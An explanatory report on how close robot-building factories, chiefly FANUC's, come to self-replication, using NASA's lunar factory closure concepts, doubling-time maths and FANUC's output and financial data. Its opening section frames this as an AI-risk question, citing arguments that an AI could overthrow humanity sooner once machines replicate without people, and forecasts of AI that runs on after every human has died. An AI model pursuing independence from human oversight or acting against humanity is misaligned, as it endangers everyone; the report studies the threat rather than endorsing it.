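# Lights-out factories and robots that build robots: what they show about how fast machines could replicate

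## What a lights-out factory is, and how to measure replication

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant, or part of one, that makes goods for a period with no workers on the floor. The name comes from the idea that machines can work in the dark. Some machine shops, phone makers and chip packagers operate this way, and so do a few factories that make robots. The best-known of these belongs to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine controls. Its robots build other robots and, by the company's account, can do so for up to 30 days without supervision. A factory where robots build robots resembles a machine that copies itself, which raises the questions of how close any real factory comes to doing that and how fast it could do it.

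The answer matters for AI risk because AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. This dependence can be seen as a safeguard, since a system that needs people has a reason not to act against them. If everyone died today, the power stations and the supply of spare parts would soon fail, so AI Impacts, a research group, describes killing all humans as suicide for the AI. But the dependence would end once machines could build and maintain more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that tentatively puts the first doubling time of self-replicating robots at about a year, points out that faster growth would, other things equal, let an AI overthrow humanity sooner. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that an AI would have far more reasons not to preserve humanity than to preserve it. Forecasts of when AI could do without people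 differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems that could keep themselves running and growing after every human had died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty years.

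### What "fully automated" can mean

Companies and reporters use the phrase "fully automated" for at least four arrangements, and they lie a long way apart.

The most modest is the unattended cell, a group of machines that one or more robots load and unload so that the whole works as a unit. A cell might be a few machine tools with an arm that puts in metal blanks and takes out finished parts. Siemens' *Lights-out factory*, a page from a company that sells factory software, acknowledges that lights-out cells are more common than lights-out factories. For makers with many product variants, it recommends a "lights-sparse" floor, where only certain operations run without people. A group of machines can save labour and still need people to run it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe six computer-controlled machine tools at Ingersoll-Rand that did the work of about 30 manual machines and 30 operators,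 but still needed three operators and a supervisor on every 12-hour shift.

A workshop may instead staff its machines by day and leave them running overnight or through the weekend. The unattended run is the time a machine, cell or line keeps producing before a person must step in. Here it lasts until the blanks run out, the output racks fill up or a tool breaks. The unattended hours depend on what the day shift prepared, so 16 of them in every 24 do not mean the workshop is two-thirds of the way to full automation.

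In a plant with no floor workers, people tend to work from a control room instead. Siemens describes staff who watch production remotely and step in when they get an alert. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was already supporting a study called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing" between 1973 and 1976. According to Freitas and Zachary, its goals explicitly included a factory that could reproduce itself. The planned "unmanned" factory would have a crew of ten, run around the clock, make about 2,000 different parts and replace a conventional factory of about 750 workers.

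Production without human input anywhere in the supply chain is a much stricter condition, because it rules out all the human work a product needs, including maintenance, programming, construction and the making of bought-in parts. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a test for it: remove every person from a sector of the economy and see how far output falls. She argues that in every major sector the fall is, and always has been, 100 per cent, because ploughs and combine harvesters do not farm by themselves. This result is the same however much the machines contribute. Farming would probably also lose well over 90 per cent of its yield without modern machinery, but it still cannot run without people. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could keep producing without people, however badly. A dark factory would run for days or weeks without people, longer than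 a farm would, but it would then stop and so fail the test.

### Closure, and NASA's lunar factory

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from a 1980 summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the results, which include designs for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. One design starts from a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Some robots pave a circular site 120 metres across with melted soil, and others dig. Under a canopy of solar cells, the factory extracts chemical elements, makes parts from them and assembles the parts. The seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, so its replication time, the time a set of machines takes to make a full copy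 of itself, is one year.

The team assumed both that year and the 100 tonnes as trial values, then added up rough estimates for the subsystems to see whether they fitted. The total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power draw between about 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts, so the design is consistent with its premises within very wide margins. The team's growth table also counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night.

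Closure is the share of what a factory needs to copy itself that it can provide on its own. The team applied the idea to matter, energy and information, so a factory that made all its own parts but relied on people on Earth to direct it would still fall short of closure. For parts, they required the factory to make every kind it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Filling any gap requires another machine, whose own parts may create new gaps. The list of parts grows without end unless making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part, in which case the list converges and a finite factory can copy itself.

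The 90 to 96 per cent closure figure in the study comes from earlier work on space manufacturing plants that did not replicate, so it does not describe the seed. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", lightweight items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team calculated closure in chemical elements for its own designs. It assumed that a factory could extract 93 per cent of each element in lunar soil. The kilograms of soil needed to supply one element for each kilogram of product are then the element's share of the product divided by 93 per cent of its share of the soil. Lunar soil in the study's data is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a machine that was half aluminium would need about 8 kg of soil per kilogram for its aluminium. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a machine that was 1 per cent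 copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram for its copper. Scarce elements like this are why the last few per cent of closure require so much more soil. The team found that processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product gave more than 90 per cent closure in every case they tried. Full closure took 45 kg for a factory restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one with the 84-element mix of American industry. They concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

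A system with the right elements is still a long way from having the right parts. The study's appendix on the subject, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, says that a rigorous proof would need a complete parts list, which would take tens of thousands of hours to compile even for a simple system. It gives a plausibility argument instead. If a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, the seed has about a million parts, perhaps of a thousand kinds, and to make them all within a year the casting robot must shape a mould about every 30 seconds. The team thought this feasible, though nobody had built the robot.

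The world economy is the one system whose closure in parts nobody disputes, since it makes every machine it uses, but people work in it at every stage. Closure and human input are therefore separate measures, and a group of factories could reach 100 per cent closure without reducing human input at all. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume treats the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" as unknown.

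Partial closure puts a ceiling on growth. Let *c* be closure by mass and *S* the mass of parts that arrives from outside each year. Every new tonne of factory uses up (1 − *c*) tonnes of those parts, so

new factory mass per year ≤ *S* / (1 − *c*).

At 95 per cent closure, each new tonne needs 50 kg from outside, so a copy of the 100-tonne lunar seed needs 5 tonnes. If only 5 tonnes arrive each year, the factory can add at most 100 tonnes a year. Its first doubling then takes one year, its second two years and its third four. To keep doubling every year, it would need 5 tonnes in the first year, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 2,560 in the tenth. A factory that is 95 per cent closed can therefore grow exponentially only if its suppliers do too, and if they depend on human labour, so does the factory's growth. Raising closure to 99 per cent would let the factory add up to 500 tonnes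 a year with the same 5 tonnes of deliveries.

Measuring closure by mass also makes a factory look more self-sufficient than it is. A robot's chips weigh very little, so a factory that made everything else could report closure above 95 per cent while depending on the chip industry, one of the most complicated in the world.

Later lunar plans have mostly kept the concept but propose different ways to achieve it. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) starts with equipment that people operate remotely and that cannot fully copy itself, then works towards full closure and autonomy. In its smallest case, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years results in 156 tonnes of industrial equipment, an outside share of about 8 per cent over the whole period. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) treats closure as a design constraint from the beginning and starts from a list of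 materials obtainable on the Moon.

### Output rate, replication time and doubling time

"One robot every ten minutes" is an output rate. Around the clock, it comes to 144 robots a day, or about 52,600 a year. The time needed for replication also depends on the size of the system that makes the robots. A production line with 100 robots on it would make another 100 in under 17 hours. But a full copy would also include the line's machine tools, building and power supply, and the plants that make its parts. If all this is worth as much as 50,000 robots, and the system could make it as readily as it makes robots, a full copy would take about a year. If it is worth 500,000 robots, the copy would take nine and a half years.

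The proviso about making everything as readily as robots is a demanding one. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume distinguishes production, in which a machine turns inputs into useful output and stays unchanged, from replication, in which it makes a complete physical copy of itself. Most robot factories only produce. Forethought expects that any real replicator would be a set of factories making parts for one another's machines, since a single robot probably could not copy itself.

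A thought experiment from the NASA study shows how misleading a fast copying rate can be. A working robot stands at the head of a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. It takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up, making two working robots. This is replication of a sort, and it takes seconds, but it is trivial because whoever built the row had already done nearly all the work. At the other extreme is a factory that starts from raw soil, which the team proposed to reach in four phases. In phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, copies its program across and switches the duplicate on, and the duplicate must then do the same. Phase B adds useful products other than robots. In phase C, the system receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots and has to make all the parts, including those of the machines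 that make parts. In phase D, it receives ores and soil. A plant where robots assemble robots from bought-in components is close to phase A, and the team expected phases C and D each to be much harder than the phases before it.

Where machines can replicate, their growth compounds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts a NASA working group's estimate that a 100-tonne lunar plant making solar cells, but no copies of itself, would need 6,000 years to produce a million tonnes of cells. If 100 tonnes of machinery doubled every year, the machinery alone would pass a million tonnes in the fourteenth year.

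Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows continuously at rate *g* is e^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years, and it has doubled when *gt* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Hence

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*.

Growth at 10 per cent a year gives a doubling time of about seven years, and growth at 100 per cent gives one of a little over eight months. A replication time of one year can give a doubling time of either a year or about eight months, and the lunar study contains both cases. If each factory builds its own copy, and the copy starts work only when finished, the number doubles once a year. After ten working years, the first of which is spent setting up, there are 512 factories. If all the factories work together on the next one, *N* of them finish it in 1/*N* of a year and it joins in at once. Ten years then yield 12,367 factories,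 a growth factor of about 2.7 a year. The totals differ only because the second method puts new machinery to use sooner.

A doubling time also has to specify what is doubling, because robots in use, yearly output, capacity and productive capital can all double at different speeds. Capacity is the most a plant could make in a period, so a company whose plant goes from half capacity to full capacity doubles its output without adding any machines.

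### Four questions for a factory

To place a real factory on these scales, we first need to know how long it runs before a person must step in, and whether that figure covers one cell, a night shift or the whole plant. A machining cell can run unattended for a long time while the assembly hall next door is full of workers.

Measuring replication also means counting the people still needed, both on the factory floor and elsewhere. How many are needed matters, as well as whether any are. Cotra asks whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, for peripheral jobs. Lee doubts it. He thinks it would need millions at least, because someone has to be at each site, such as a particular mine in Chile, to do the 1 per cent of the work that the machines there cannot.

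It helps to know what the factory must buy from outside, who makes those parts, how much labour that takes, and whether the suppliers could expand as fast as the factory. For a robot maker, the parts can include chips, motors, bearings and reducers, which are the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints.

The last question is how fast capacity has grown. Much of any past growth depended on construction crews and machinery bought from outside, so past growth rates show how fast an industry expands with human help and under ordinary demand. They don't set an upper limit on what machines could do alone, but anyone forecasting much faster growth has to explain what would change.

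## FANUC's robot factories: what runs unattended and what people do

Much of FANUC's fame for having robots build robots in the dark comes from a June 2003 article in the magazine Business 2.0, in which Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported that FANUC had been running a lights-out factory since 2001. Robots there built about 50 other robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Gary Zywiol, a FANUC vice president, said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. According to the headline, the 1980s vision of factories where robots do all the work had come true.

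Writers have repeated the two figures ever since, often without citing a source. RCR Wireless, a telecoms trade publication, does credit the 2003 article, which appeared on CNN's website. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) gives them as "one estimate". *How bright is the future of automation*, an article on an industry website, says the robots "self-replicate" and handle everything from the delivery of parts to shipment. FANUC has encouraged this picture by describing its plants as "fully automated factories" in a text it supplied for Packaging World's *Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*.

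The figure of 50 robots a day is long out of date. It comes to about 1,500 a month, and FANUC was making around 8,000 a month by the time of its 750,000th robot, according to the International Federation of Robotics notice *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. The 30-day figure is harder to interpret, because FANUC's own descriptions of its plants show people working at several of the stages from raw castings to final test. Every stage would have to run without help for a month for FANUC to make 1,500 robots unattended, as the two figures together suggest it could.

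### What the 30 days covered

Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, describes FANUC's system for 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unattended manufacturing. The account is based on an interview with Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese company Seibu Electric, who created the system's material handling. Kusuda complains that other reports on the unmanned factory discuss only its intelligent robots, not the material handling that made it possible. To run for 30 days, the factory needs 30 days' worth of blanks in store and machinery that can fetch them and put the finished parts away.

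Mazak, a Japanese machine-tool maker, also had a target of 720 hours at its British plant, where a FANUC robot loaded one of the lathes. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) quotes the plant's machining manager, Dave Simkin, as saying that 720 hours "runs off the lips quite easily" until one understands everything that has to last that long. The cutting fluid must not run low. The machine needs enough duplicate tools to replace worn ones, and someone occasionally has to change the chuck jaws, which grip the part and must suit its diameter. The cell made 300 parts a month from castings that weighed up to 140 kg, so a month's supply could weigh up to 42 tonnes.

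Mazak also made the robot's work easier by modifying castings so that the robot did not have to orient them, and by keeping the more complex parts on a second lathe with an operator. Since that operator had to be in the area anyway, the plant saw no need to automate the second lathe. The cell had been in use for over a year, but 720 hours was still a goal.

FANUC's current claims about unattended running also concern machining. Its site overview, *Factories*, gives "long hours of continuous unmanned machining" as an example of what automation has achieved at headquarters. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says the machining factories can run unmanned for long hours, "including nights and weekends". Neither mentions 30 days, or any unattended run in robot assembly. The 30-day figure most likely described how long machining equipment could keep running on stored material. It may have covered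 more than machining, because Kusuda reports that FANUC used Mori's concept throughout its production facilities. But the figure described what the system could do, and none of these accounts documents a month in which nobody entered the factory.

### From raw casting to finished part

FANUC's largest machining factory opened in September 2018 at the foot of Mount Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. It covers about 40,000 square metres and makes parts for robots such as the ARC Mate and the R-2000. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how work moves from one end of the building to the other, with driverless vehicles carrying parts between the stages.

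The raw pieces arrive in random positions, and a robot has to find one and pick it up, a task known as bin picking. It uses an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, depending on the material. Because robot parts have complicated shapes, the robots can also switch to hands with fingertips that suit the piece.

Machining takes place in 13 cell systems, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, for a total of 52 to 78 of each. A robot locates a piece with a camera, grips it with a hand that adjusts to its size, loads it into the machine and removes it after cutting. If the camera fails to find the piece, the system tries again without stopping. FANUC considers preventing such minor stoppages the key to running the factory.

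A large robot holds and turns each cut part while a small robot removes the burrs, or rough edges. The large robot replaces a frame that workers used to fasten the parts into. After the parts are cleaned, automatic equipment feeds them to a machine that measures their dimensions. A conveyor then carries finished parts to the robot factory next door.

FANUC describes all this as automated "from input to output", but it also lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the processes that are difficult to automate and calls them ongoing challenges. Visual inspection is presumably hard to automate partly because a measuring machine compares a part with known dimensions, while a person can also notice a flaw that nobody thought to specify.

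People are in the building often enough that FANUC uses sensors to track temperature and humidity, partly to prevent heatstroke, whereas Zywiol described a factory with the air conditioning off. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a similar concern for workers at a plant that opened in June 2024. Mist from cutting fluid had made the two older factories harsh places to work, so the company improved the ventilation in the new one. The plant connects its machining cells to an automatic warehouse. It also changes chuck jaws and supplies cutting fluid automatically, two jobs that Simkin had listed as obstacles at Mazak 16 years earlier.

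### Assembly and testing

Assembly depends more on people. FANUC's *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023), an issue of the company's newsletter, describes Tsukuba Robot Factory #1, which opened in August 2018. Robots do the work in some of its assembly cells, but the factory also has a "manual assembly process". FANUC introduced collaborative robots there, which can work beside people without a safety fence, to tighten bolts more reliably and reduce the number of workers needed. People were therefore still assembling robots in 2023, even though the factory was only five years old and contributed to a capacity of more than 15,000 robots a month.

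Testing needs less human help. Assembled robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously under automatic control. FANUC then inspects them before shipment but doesn't say whether people do the inspections.

Making the electronics also takes people. FANUC's *NEWS 2023-Ⅱ* (2023) describes a soldering line for circuit boards at the company's factory in Mibu. A worker inserts the components, and a collaborative robot fixes a bar across the board to stop it warping. After soldering, the robot takes the bar off, and the worker removes the board and checks it by eye. The line used to need two workers and now needs one. On another line, which makes screens for machine controls, two collaborative robots and four smaller robot units apply sealant and do precise insertions, while workers supply the parts and take away the finished screens.

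The table puts these newsletter reports together with FANUC's factory-by-factory descriptions. "None mentioned" means only that the company describes no workers at that stage.

| Stage | What robots and other machines do | What workers do |
|---|---|---|
| Die-cast motor parts | Cast, unload, bend and deburr | None mentioned |
| Pressed motor parts | Unload, inspect and measure | None mentioned |
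| Painting | Wash, mask and paint | None mentioned |
| Servo motors | Retrieve parts, assemble, test and pack, with "a high level of automation" | None mentioned |
| Servo amplifiers, which power the motors | Fit circuit boards, cooling fins and fans into the housing, then test | None mentioned |
| Circuit boards (one soldering line) | Attach and remove the anti-warping bar | Insert components, remove boards, inspect by eye |
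| Robots | Assemble in some cells, transport, test | Assemble, with help from collaborative robots |
| Robodrill machining centres | Assemble units such as tool changers | Assemble spindles beside collaborative robots |
| Roboshot moulding machines and Robocut wire-cutting machines | Help to assemble heavy parts | Assemble heavy parts with collaborative robots |

FANUC's photographs of the Roboshot and Robocut factories show a worker and a collaborative robot assembling a unit together. The company says it divides the work this way because robots excel at high-precision work and simple repetition, while people are better at handling small parts and at inspection. The amplifier line fits this explanation. It automates every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing, but someone has to make the boards before they reach the line.

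FANUC also makes many of the parts in its robots, including motors, sensors, amplifiers, controllers and painted castings. It makes some of the machines that produce these parts too, such as the Roboshots that mould its plastic components and a line of Robodrills that cuts parts for its motors. FANUC therefore goes further than phase A of the NASA study's scheme, in which a robot only assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. But the company lists no factory for chips, bearings or reducers, and the world supply of reducers could limit robot production. A full copy of FANUC's system would also need new Robodrills and Roboshots, which workers help to build.

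### Why a month without a stop is so hard

Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, points out that a plant where machines do all the direct work still needs support staff to get it going again when something goes wrong. Trouble feeding parts to an automatic assembly line causes minor stoppages, which Yamafuji counts among the most serious and frequent problems. After studying feeding faults at seven companies and running trials on a pilot plant, Yamafuji was confident that intelligent robots could replace the support staff.

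Faults that are rare at any one machine become frequent in a long line. Suppose that a line has *N* stations, that a fault at any of them stops the whole line, and that each needs a person once in *T* hours on average. If the faults occur at random and independently, the line stops every *T*/*N* hours on average, and

chance of running *t* hours without a stop = e^(−*Nt*/*T*).

If each of 200 stations needs a person once in 1,000 hours on average, the line stops about every five hours. Its chance of running for 720 hours without a stop is e^(−144), which is effectively zero. For an even chance, the expected number of stops, *Nt*/*T*, has to equal the natural logarithm of 2, which means each station can need a person only once in about 208,000 hours, or nearly 24 years. For a 90 per cent chance, the average interval for each station has to be about 156 years.

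Factories can avoid this requirement by dividing their machines into independent cells. A cell of five machine tools and five robots, about the size of those at Tsukuba, would stop every 100 hours on average if each machine counts as a station with the same fault rate. It would have an 85 per cent chance of running through a 16-hour night without stopping, and a 54 per cent chance of running through a 62-hour weekend. When one cell stops, the others carry on. Thirteen such cells, left alone for 16 hours, would make on average about 92 per cent of their fault-free output. If the same 130 stations formed a single line, they would make about 42 per cent.

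Separate cells make it practical to run unattended overnight or over a weekend, but they are not enough for a month. Over 720 hours, the 13 cells would average only about 14 per cent of their fault-free output, because most would stop within the first week and stay stopped. A claim that a factory "ran unattended for 30 days" could therefore be true even if only one cell was still working at the end.

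Longer runs require machines that recover from faults on their own. For one of these cells to have an even chance of lasting 720 hours, each station could need a person no more than once in about 10,400 hours. Automatic recovery would have to clear about 90 per cent of the faults that now need someone, or 99.5 per cent in the 200-station line. The repeated attempts at Tsukuba when a camera misses a piece are an example of such recovery. Similarly, duplicate tools let a machine keep working when one wears out.

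Buffers, which are small stores of parts between stations, keep a station running while the machine before it is down. If a station uses one part every two minutes, a buffer of 60 parts lasts two hours. In that time the machine may clear the fault by itself, or a technician may arrive. If neither happens, the buffer runs out and the station stops.

FANUC's sheet-metal factory has made cabinets for robot controllers since 2000. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes it as the company's first attempt at full automation, with robots cutting, bending, welding and painting the metal. At first, parts handling was inefficient and minor stoppages were a problem. A second building, in 2011, had a new layout with buffers and storage racks to cut waiting time, and robots with built-in vision to improve reliability. When FANUC renewed the original building in 2022, it fitted wireless devices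 to avoid trouble with cables and added equipment that cleans the dies automatically. The lights-out claim dates from about a year after that first attempt at full automation, but two decades later FANUC was still working on the stoppages, and its goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

An unattended factory may still need people on call at home. Machine Design describes Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts that leaves lathes running all night and all weekend. In the early years, when a machine stopped, it automatically phoned an employee, who had to get up and come in to restart it. Operators now check an app to decide whether to make the trip, and may leave the machine until morning if it had only two hours of work left.

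A factory can also need someone every few hours and still use very little labour. If the 200-station line stops every five hours and each stop takes ten minutes to fix, it loses about 3 per cent of its time, and one technician could in principle look after 30 such lines. Stretching the unattended run from five hours to 720 would save the company only a thirtieth of a technician per line, so it has little commercial reason to try. But if an AI system had to run the line without people, the line would stay stopped after a fault unless machines could make the repair.

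### Staffing since 1981

FANUC's robot plant of 1981 had 100 workers, each doing the work of five, so automation had removed about 80 per cent of the labour, but the plant still needed the rest. The company soon began using robots for assembly as well as for loading machines. Hartley (1983) reported in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* that a new factory used many robots to assemble motors, and *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes a servo-motor factory that relied mainly on robots for both machining and assembly.

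By 2014, a visitor could walk through a FANUC factory and see almost nobody. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open day at the headquarters in Oshino, where more than 2,700 robots worked across 20 factories. The visitors passed long rows of untended machines, and the crowd stared when they spotted a single worker with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. Jonathan Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, writes that only four people per shift supervise one robot plant at Oshino.

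Four people per shift is plausible for supervising machinery that is running well. But that figure undercounts the people needed to make a FANUC robot, because it leaves out the circuit-board workers at Mibu and the manual assembly at Tsukuba. It may also leave out people who do repairs and programming but are not on the shift.

FANUC had about 10,000 employees in 2026, according to Google Finance. That figure covers the whole group, including its laboratories and service business, so it is not directly comparable with the 100 workers of 1981 or the four supervisors. FANUC says its own factories use "thousands" of controls, robots and machine tools combined. Anderson's count of 2,700 robots is more precise, but it covers only Oshino and predates the 2018 factories at Tsukuba. None of the employee figures includes the people who make the parts and materials that FANUC buys.

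## How fast FANUC's robot production has grown

FANUC began commercial production of robots in 1977. In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the company planned to double its output to about 185 robots a month, starting in September. Its factory ran around the clock, at times with only one person on the floor. By late 2017 FANUC could build 6,000 robots a month, and a plant due to open in 2018 would raise that to 11,000, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *FANUC Marks Production of 500,000th Robot* (2017). Growth from 185 to 11,000 robots a month over 35 years is 5.9 doublings, or one about every six years.

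That calculation slightly overstates growth because it starts from planned output and ends with capacity. In 2021 FANUC was actually making about 8,000 robots a month. Using that figure, output grew from 185 to 8,000 robots a month, doubling about once every seven years.

| Date | Robots a month | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | about 185 | Planned output |
| 2003 | about 1,500 | Output, from 50 a day |
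| 2017 | 6,000 | Capacity |
| 2018 | 11,000 | Planned capacity with the new plant |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | Output |
| 2023 | more than 15,000 | Capacity |

FANUC's robot production did not visibly grow faster once its robot cells could run unattended for long periods. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates unmanned machining at night to 1980, and robot cells that could run unattended for 720 hours to 2002. Output doubled about every 6.6 years between 1983 and 2003, and about every 7.5 years between 2003 and 2021. The 2003 figure comes from a magazine article, so the difference between the two periods may not be real.

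The total number of robots FANUC has ever made also took just under six years to double. It announced its 500,000th robot in November 2017 and its millionth in September 2023 (Manufacturing AUTOMATION, *Major milestone*, 2023). This adds little evidence of growth, because a running total keeps rising even when monthly output stays the same. Over those 70 months, FANUC made an average of about 7,100 robots a month, roughly two-thirds of the 11,000 it could make for most of that time.

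For the most recent years, FANUC publishes robot sales in yen, not in units. FANUC's *Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports robot sales of 378.6 billion yen, 14.9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, sales would double in five years. However, the increase followed a slack period, and the group's total sales were less than 1 per cent higher than three years earlier.

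FANUC's *Financial Results for the Three Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports robot sales of 96.1 billion yen between April and June 2026, up 18.7 per cent on the same months of 2025, and orders of 97.9 billion yen, up 8.1 per cent. Over the same period the yen lost about 9 per cent of its value against the dollar and 12 per cent against the euro, which raises the yen value of foreign sales. Since FANUC sells about 95 per cent of its robots by value outside Japan, the number of robots ordered may not have risen.

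### What the 2018 expansion took

FANUC announced the new plant in the city of Chikusei on 27 April 2017. FANUC's *Investments in the Construction of Robot Factory* (2017) describes two buildings with a combined floor area of about 166,000 square metres, one for machining and one for making robots. The plant would start with a capacity of 2,000 robots a month and increase gradually to 4,000. FANUC expected to pay about 63 billion yen for the land, the buildings and the first phase of equipment.

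Production began in August 2018, as planned. FANUC therefore took 16 months from the announcement to increase its capacity by about a third, and the site had room to add the same amount again.

The plant accounts for at most 4,000 of the 5,000 robots a month that FANUC was adding. The rest may have come from a machining factory at headquarters, which could make parts for 1,000 robots a month as well as for moulding and wire-cutting machines. That factory's building alone cost about 6.5 billion yen, according to FANUC's *Factory Expansion and New Factory Construction* (2018).

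The 63 billion yen also excludes the factories that supply the plant. FANUC had planned to spend about 100 billion yen on its Mibu site, which was due to start production in October 2016 with a capacity of 60,000 servo motors a month, along with amplifiers and machine controls. A typical industrial robot has six joints with a motor at each, so building 2,000 robots a month takes 12,000 motors, a fifth of Mibu's initial capacity. Including a fifth of Mibu's cost would add about 20 billion yen to the cost of the expansion, not counting outside suppliers' plants.

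People as well as machines contributed to FANUC's expansion. Its workforce rose 40 per cent, from 6,738 in March 2017 to 9,432 in March 2023, while its robot capacity grew by at least 150 per cent. Many of the new employees may work in sales or service, so these figures don't show how much labour it takes to build each robot.

### Whether demand or replication set the pace

Someone who doubts that machines could replicate quickly could cite FANUC's record. The company has used robots to make robots for four decades, and its output has grown by about 10 per cent a year. Many successful manufacturers have grown that fast without using their products to make more of the same products.

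Growth compounds only if the new robots are used to make more robots, and FANUC sells most of its robots to car makers and other manufacturers. The company could not have used many more of them in its existing plants anyway. According to FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2025), robots already serve nearly 100 per cent of the machine tools in its own machining factories.

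FANUC also does not put most of its profits into new factories. In the year to March 2026, it wrote down the value of its existing assets by 47.8 billion yen and invested less than half that amount, 22 billion yen, in buildings and equipment. It paid its shareholders 94 billion yen in dividends and ended the year with 718 billion yen in cash and bank deposits, according to FANUC's *Consolidated Annual Financial Results* (2026). A company trying to replicate as fast as possible would have spent that money on factories.

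FANUC made fewer robots than it could have because it had no buyers for the extra ones. In 2021 it was using about 73 per cent of its capacity. When the trade dispute between the United States and China and then the pandemic reduced sales, it cut investment from 133 billion yen in the year to March 2019 to 19 billion two years later. From late 2022 it had too much unsold stock, a problem it had largely resolved by March 2025.

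FANUC (2026) told investors in July that it had "room to manufacture more" robots and could meet demand for now by adding equipment to existing buildings. It would consider new buildings if AI-equipped robots sold better than it expected. FANUC (2026) is also spending $90 million on a site in Michigan, due for completion in late 2027, with space where it could make robots if it decides to.

Demand has not always been what limited production. FANUC says it expanded its robot capacity because delivery times had been long, so at some point customers wanted robots faster than it could supply them. In July 2026 it was having trouble getting parts, including chips, electrical components and mechanical parts, although it said its production capacity had not reached its limit. Deliveries in China had slowed, and some customers there had bought from competitors instead. A factory with only partial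 closure cannot make more than its suppliers' parts allow, even if it has idle machines.

Demand also depends on what robots can do. A manufacturer buys another robot only if its work is worth more than the cost of buying, installing and programming it. FANUC's own factories still employ people for assembly and inspection, and people build those factories. If robots could do all those jobs cheaply, they would have far more buyers, including FANUC itself. Weak demand therefore results partly from the robots' limitations, not only from outside conditions that hid how fast they could replicate.

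Making robots with robots was not enough to produce rapid growth at FANUC when those robots could do only some of the work and most of the robots made went to customers. FANUC's record provides little evidence about how fast production would grow if robots could do nearly all the work and their owner reinvested everything.

### What if FANUC had kept its robots?

One way to estimate the speed of such growth is to calculate how long FANUC takes to make as many robots as it uses. At 8,000 a month, it would need about ten days to match the 2,700 robots that its headquarters had in 2014. Nobody seems to have published a full count for all its plants, but if they now contain 10,000, it would take a little over five weeks.

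These times are far too short to be replication times. Doubling every ten days would turn 2,700 robots into more than 100 trillion within a year. The calculation fails for the same reason as the NASA team's row of robots that each lack one fuse. An extra 10,000 robots would have no machine tools to load, no building to stand in and no parts to assemble.

A better estimate compares the value of everything FANUC uses for production with the value it adds each year. Value added is a company's sales minus what it pays other firms for parts, materials and services. Dividing by sales would credit FANUC with its suppliers' work. After allowing for wear on buildings and machines, value added is roughly operating profit plus the cost of employees:

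payback time = productive capital / (operating profit + labour costs).

FANUC reports its whole business as a single segment, so its accounts do not separate the capital used for robots from that used for machine controls and other products. In March 2026 it had 591 billion yen of land, buildings and equipment, or 426 billion without the land. It also had 292 billion yen of materials, unfinished work and finished products. The calculation excludes cash and investments because they do not make anything.

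Operating profit was 184 billion yen. The accounts don't include a total for wages, but if each of about 10,100 employees costs 10 million yen a year, labour costs are 101 billion yen and value added, the sum of profit and labour costs, is 285 billion. The table shows how the result depends on what counts as capital and on whether the money now spent on wages can be reinvested.

| Capital counted | Billion yen | Years, reinvesting profit only | Years, reinvesting profit and wages |
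|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | 426 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Buildings, equipment and stocks | 719 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Buildings, equipment, stocks and land | 884 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The middle row is probably the fairest estimate, since a working copy of FANUC would need stocks of parts, but robots cannot manufacture land. The wage assumption has a fairly small effect. At 15 million yen per employee, the 2.5 years would fall to 2.1.

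These figures are closer to a replication time because they include the machine tools, buildings and stocks that the robot count leaves out. Robots are a small part of the total. If FANUC still makes about 8,000 a month, its sales come to roughly 4 million yen per robot. At that price, even 10,000 robots would be worth about 40 billion yen, less than 6 per cent of the 719 billion yen total. Forethought uses the same method for US manufacturing as a whole.

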